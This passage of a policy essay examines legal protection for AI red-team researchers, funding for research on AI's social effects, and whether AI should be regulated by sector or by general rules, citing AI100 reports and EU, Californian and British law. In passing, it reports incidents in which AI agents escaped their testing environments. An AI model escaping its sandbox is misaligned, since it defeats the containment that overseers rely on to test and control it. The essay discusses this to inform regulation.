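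Companies have a serious security reason to be wary of exempting researchers. A request for help with a cyberattack looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal types it, so criminals could try to claim the exemption. Testers may also come across other people's private data. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how testers behave. Testers would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. Those who found private data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues add that current practice discourages honest people from studying weaknesses that criminals exploit anyway.

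Their reply is more convincing about lawsuits than about accounts. A court can examine a tester's conduct months later, but a company has to decide within seconds whether to answer a request, and it cannot take back a dangerous answer. Advance approval makes sense for research on weapons or hacking, especially if the approving body is responsible for misuse, as they propose. It seems excessive for a test of a hiring tool, which produces only a list of candidates. They also concede that advance approval would do little good if companies accepted only a few partners.

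*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports on. The shared system is needed because one flaw may affect several developers' models.

### Funding for research on social effects

Research on AI's effects needs funding as well as legal permission. The 2016 panel wrote that society was "underinvesting" in research on AI's social implications, but did not say how much society was spending or how much would be enough. The panel's questions for such research included who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes or an intelligent medical device fails, and how society can prevent unlawful discrimination by AI. It also asked who should gain from the efficiencies AI brings, and what protection people should get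 when AI makes their skills obsolete.

Answering these questions takes several disciplines. Deciding who should pay for a crash requires an engineer to establish what failed and a lawyer to work out who owed the victim a duty. An economist can estimate how a given liability rule would change the cars that companies build.

However, the panel also listed "basic research into intelligence" among the questions the money should cover, so a funder who took this literally could count a grant for better machine learning as following the advice. To judge whether anyone acted on the recommendation, we have to separate spending on AI research in general from spending on research into AI's social effects, and published totals seldom show them separately.

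In AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* (2021), the next AI100 panel similarly asked governments to invest much more in research and regulation, and in multidisciplinary work to support both. The panel put US government spending on unclassified AI research and development at about $1.5 billion in 2020, compared with the $1.1 billion that the National Science and Technology Council had reported for 2015, and noted that leading companies were spending far more. The $1.5 billion covers AI research of every kind, and the panel gave no separate figure for research on social effects.

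Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $5.05 billion in federal AI-related grants in 2024. About 42% came from the Department of Health and Human Services and 38% from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The published figures do not distinguish a health grant for software that reads scans from one for a study of whether that software fails some groups of patients.

These figures are also a poor guide to growth. In Stanford HAI's series, federal AI spending of all types was only about $0.12 billion in 2015, roughly a ninth of the Council's figure for that year, probably because the series counts money only when AI appears in the record of an award. Part of the steep rise since then may therefore come from agencies mentioning AI more often in their grants.

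A few programmes clearly fit the panel's request. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each pledged up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF and NIST put $20 million into an institute led by the University of Maryland, where computer scientists work with scholars of law and society. Together these sums are less than 1% of the federal AI grants made in 2024 alone.

Some of this kind of work then lost support. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, and named research on diversity and misinformation as examples. A study of discrimination by a hiring algorithm could easily count as diversity research. The NSF soon ended more than 1,500 grants across all fields. The Trump administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress approved about $8.75 billion,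 but this did not guarantee money for any particular subject.

Philanthropic pledges have grown. In 2017 a group of foundations and technology investors set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, and only part of it will go to research, since the programme also supports education, culture and other practical work. By comparison, private investment in AI in the US was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

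These data are not enough to tell whether the gap the panel described has narrowed. The federal totals do not separate out research on social effects, and the individual programmes and pledges are too few to estimate a total from. Even a clear rise in spending would not settle the question, because there are far more AI systems to study than in 2016. Funders could make a comparison possible by labelling grants by the question they address, which would distinguish studies of who should pay for a driverless car's crash from projects to improve the car's vision.

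## Regulation by sector or for AI in general

If outside research shows that a hiring tool ranks women lower, someone still needs the power to make the vendor fix it. The 2016 panel wanted that power to stay with the agencies responsible for particular fields, and its consensus was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided". This advice appears in the policy chapter but is not one of the three numbered recommendations.

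### The panel's two reasons

The AI100 panel's first reason against regulating AI in general was that AI has no clear definition because "it isn't any one thing". Earlier in its report, the panel had placed intelligence on a spectrum that includes thermostats, calculators and the human brain. It had also noted that people tend to stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. A law that adopted the panel's broad view would cover thermostats, and one that listed the techniques of 2016 would soon miss new ones.

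The other reason was that risks differ greatly between domains. At the time, the Federal Aviation Administration required operators to keep drones in sight and away from airports. These rules make sense for a machine that could hit an aircraft but are useless for a lending algorithm, whose main danger is discrimination.

The argument that risks differ between domains is stronger than the argument that the term "AI" is vague. Lawmakers can work around a vague term by defining a narrower class of systems for one law, as the EU and California later did. But drones and lending algorithms pose different risks however AI is defined, so a law that covers both must be either very vague or a bundle of separate rules.

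### How American agencies divide the work

The panel described an arrangement in which an AI system's use determines which agency oversees it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in devices that diagnose or treat patients, including how developers engineer the software. The Federal Aviation Administration oversees drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees AI in financial markets, for example in high-frequency trading. The Federal Trade Commission covers consumer AI products.

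The panel expected that established regulatory regimes would need to be adapted or "in some cases fundamentally reconfigured", though it did not name the cases. It gave one example of a modest adaptation, in which the federal road safety agency had decided that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car. The panel preferred distinct rules for each industry, which is compatible with rebuilding the agency that writes them.

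The panel acknowledged that AI raises similar problems in many industries, including liability. Courts normally award compensation only for foreseeable injuries, so if an AI system behaves in a way its designers could not have foreseen, the victim may get nothing, whether the injury happens in a hospital, on a road or in a warehouse. The panel saw a "growing disconnect" between governing AI one context at a time and considering the themes those contexts share. It admitted that a new body setting standards across contexts "could be tempting", but it proposed little to close the gap apart from more expertise.

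### What the panel inferred from privacy law

The panel drew its advice on how to write rules from a five-country study of privacy regulation by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. Mulligan sat on AI100's Standing Committee. Companies in Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, developed a "compliance mentality" and concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but demanded more transparency and enforced their rules. Companies there hired privacy staff, consulted outsiders and adapted their practices as technology changed.

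According to the panel, a company that is given a fixed list of steps can stop at the end of the list, even if a new product creates a danger the list omits, while a company with a broad duty has to work out what the duty requires. Transparency then lets journalists and campaigners challenge the company's answer, and the bad publicity gets the board's attention. The panel concluded that AI regulators should encourage this kind of responsibility, "rather than narrow compliance".

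The comparison covers only five countries, which differ in much besides the detail of their privacy rules, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. It also does not support regulation by sector. The panel counted both Germany and the United States as successes, though Germany had a general data protection law and the United States had separate privacy laws for fields such as health and finance. A general AI law with broad duties could therefore follow the panel's advice on drafting just as well as a sectoral law could.

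### One model in three products

Regulation by sector leaves a gap when one software component has many uses. This problem led the panel to ask for more expert regulators. The component's supplier may not even know that a customer has put it in a medical device.

According to AI100, American policy defined critical infrastructure by the final use of a system, not by the industry that produced the software. Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against being designated as critical, arguing that regulation would slow their product development. The panel expected interest in regulating the software to grow as power companies, banks and other operators adopted AI.

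A general-purpose model is a component with unusually many uses. Suppose a developer sells three customers access to a language model. A device maker uses it to draft diagnoses from patients' records, a broker uses it to make trades based on news, and a third company uses it to build a chatbot for the public.

| Product | Agency | Company it oversees | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic device | FDA | Device maker | Demand evidence that the device is safe and effective, often before sale |
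| Trading tool | SEC | Broker | Require controls that block excessive orders before they reach the market |
| Chatbot | FTC | Chatbot company | Act against unfair or deceptive practices, usually after they begin |

Now suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version occasionally overlooks the word "not". The device reports a tumour that a radiologist had ruled out. The trading tool buys shares after a company announces that a merger will not go ahead, and the chatbot recommends a medicine that the user should not take. The FDA can make the device maker test the new version, and the broker's order limits may contain its losses. But each agency sees only an odd failure in one product. None of the three is responsible for approving the model itself or collecting the reports that would reveal a common cause. The federal testing institute examines some models before release, but only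 if their developers agree.

Sector agencies have some indirect power over the developer. A device maker that has to prove its product safe will ask the developer for test results and advance notice of updates. But the developer may refuse if medical customers bring in only 1% of its revenue. The device maker must then find another supplier or test the model from outside, without knowing what the developer changed.

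### The panels of 2021 and 2026

In 2021, the second panel still described AI as "not just one technology but a constellation of capabilities", and gave this as the reason the United States regulates individual products. It thought a cross-industry approach could bring more consistency but that it was "still too early" to design one well. This approach would address specific issues, such as the use of data, and so would be narrower than a general AI law.

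The 2021 panel was more worried than its predecessor about gaps and delays in regulation. It cited social media as a technology that no agency was clearly responsible for. It also warned that lawmaking is slow and that rules are hard to change. Among other things, it suggested concentrating on the riskiest activities and trying out rules before adopting them widely. The FAA already tried out rules at drone test sites, which sent data and incident reports to its rule-makers.

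By 2026 the first panel's premise that AI systems were specialised tools no longer held. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist and chair of the third panel, said that general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021 (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) lists the panel's twelve main findings, one of which is that AI governance is fragmented, with little agreement among states on its direction, and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

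None of the twelve findings recommends sectoral or general regulation. The panel's main concern about government action seems to have been relations between states. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), relying on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, reported the panel's view that AI summit declarations have no legal force and that rules to address AI's risks will require cooperation between the United States and China. The panel was pessimistic about such cooperation because both countries treat AI as a race they have to win.

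This pessimism matters more for rules on models than for rules on uses. A country can set standards for AI in its own hospitals on its own authority, but it has much less control over how companies abroad train their models. The panel found that a few American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced development. Fragmentation between countries is also a different problem from the division of work among American agencies, so the finding doesn't show whether the 2016 panel's advice was right.

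### Which current rules cover uses and which cover models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both specific uses of AI and general-purpose models. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of general-purpose models to document each model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. This partly addresses the component problem. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

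The rules for particular uses of AI have proved harder to put into practice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission wanted companies to have technical standards before the rules applied. Its proposal left the main duties of model developers in place.

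California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. This resembles the approach the 2016 panel liked in American and German privacy law, because each company chooses its methods but has to disclose them. However, the law concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it probably would not cover the model that overlooks "not".

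*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California went further in November 2026 and proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Both proposals would apply to developers directly, whatever products use their models.

The federal government has tried to restrain the states. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The state rules on models cover a technology that the panel did not think existed in 2016. If Congress or the courts removed those rules without a federal replacement,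 American oversight of models would fall largely to the agencies the panel described.

Bills before Congress could fill the gap. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues say creates a "federal floor", normally a minimum that states can exceed with stricter laws. The bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human help. This is a rule about models, since the danger would arise inside the developer's laboratory.

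Britain's system is the closest to the panel's advice. Under a 2023 policy, existing regulators apply shared principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. The medicines regulator would handle the diagnostic device and the financial regulator the trading tool. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, call the British approach less cautious than the EU's but more willing than the American one to address risks. The shared principles bring some consistency, but they do not make anyone responsible for a model used by firms under different regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill to test models. The inspection powers that the government was reportedly seeking in October 2026 would therefore move Britain closer to regulating models by law.

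### The case for sector agencies

Sector agencies know how AI is used in their industries, so they can judge which errors are tolerable. The FDA can ask whether a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and how often a tired doctor will accept the software's suggestion without checking it. It could not answer either question by testing the model alone. Sector agencies also have legal powers, inspectors and relationships with the companies they oversee. A bad rule from one agency harms only its own industry, not every industry as a bad general rule would.

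The pace of adoption may also favour sector agencies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to retrain staff, rearrange its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If most of AI's effects depend on such changes, agencies have time to respond and can influence how organisations use the technology. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument gives the sector approach some support even if the 2016 panel was wrong to expect gradual technical progress.

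It gives less support where no organisation has to change. A criminal, for example, can use a cloned voice without any organisation's approval. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would happen within a few companies that are already reorganising their work around AI.

### The case for general rules

Some products, such as a chatbot that answers questions about both rashes and pensions, do not clearly belong to any one agency. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by the use its maker intends, so a company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant may avoid medical rules even if millions of people consult it about their health. The FTC can act if the company deceives its customers, but this is a poor substitute for checking the advice beforehand.

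Other risks arise before a model has any particular use. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. Such an agent may not yet be part of a device, a trading tool or a chatbot, in which case no sector agency is responsible for it. Model theft creates a similar problem, because rules for legitimate customers do not apply to the thief.

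*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates two sources of change in risk. Better capabilities make some harmful activities cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale, while wider adoption brings risks into more businesses and decisions. Its example of misuse is synthetic speech that imitates technical support staff and tricks people into paying fees or installing malware. The distinction suggests that both kinds of regulation have limits. Rules on how AI is used can manage adoption, but they do little about capabilities that criminals can obtain. Dangerous capabilities can be restricted through rules on models, though these cannot ensure that a hospital uses a harmless model sensibly.

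General rules can also save agencies work. If ten agencies want to know how easily a model reveals private data, one good test could serve them all. But it is hard to decide which models the rules should cover. A computing threshold is easy to measure and avoids having to define AI, but it is only a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable.

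### Dividing responsibility between the two

A mixed system would make whoever can best control each risk responsible for it. A central body would check developers for dangers that do not depend on how a model is used, such as help with cyberattacks or weak protection against theft. Sector agencies would decide whether a product containing the model was good enough for its purpose. Aviation works somewhat like this, since the FAA certifies engines separately from aircraft. But an engine maker knows its engine will power an aircraft, whereas a model's developer cannot test for every use its customers will invent.

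In the example of the missing "not", the developer would have to tell all three customers about the update. The device maker would report the false tumour to the FDA, which would pass the report to the central body. That body could then ask the developer whether the model was at fault and warn the SEC and FTC before the problem affected more of the companies they regulate. Neither a central body without sector reports nor agencies working alone could do this as quickly.

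Under this arrangement, the device maker may assume the central body has checked the model, while the central body assumes the device maker has checked it for medical use. The law therefore needs to assign each check to one party. Small companies may also struggle to meet two sets of requirements, which is a reason to limit the duties on models to the largest developers and to let device makers reuse those developers' test results.

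A mixed system is closer to the 2016 advice than it may seem. The panel objected to rules for AI as a whole and expected various industries to need their own rules. Developing large general-purpose models has since become an industry, with identifiable companies and distinctive risks, so rules for it would not apply to most other AI, such as thermostats.
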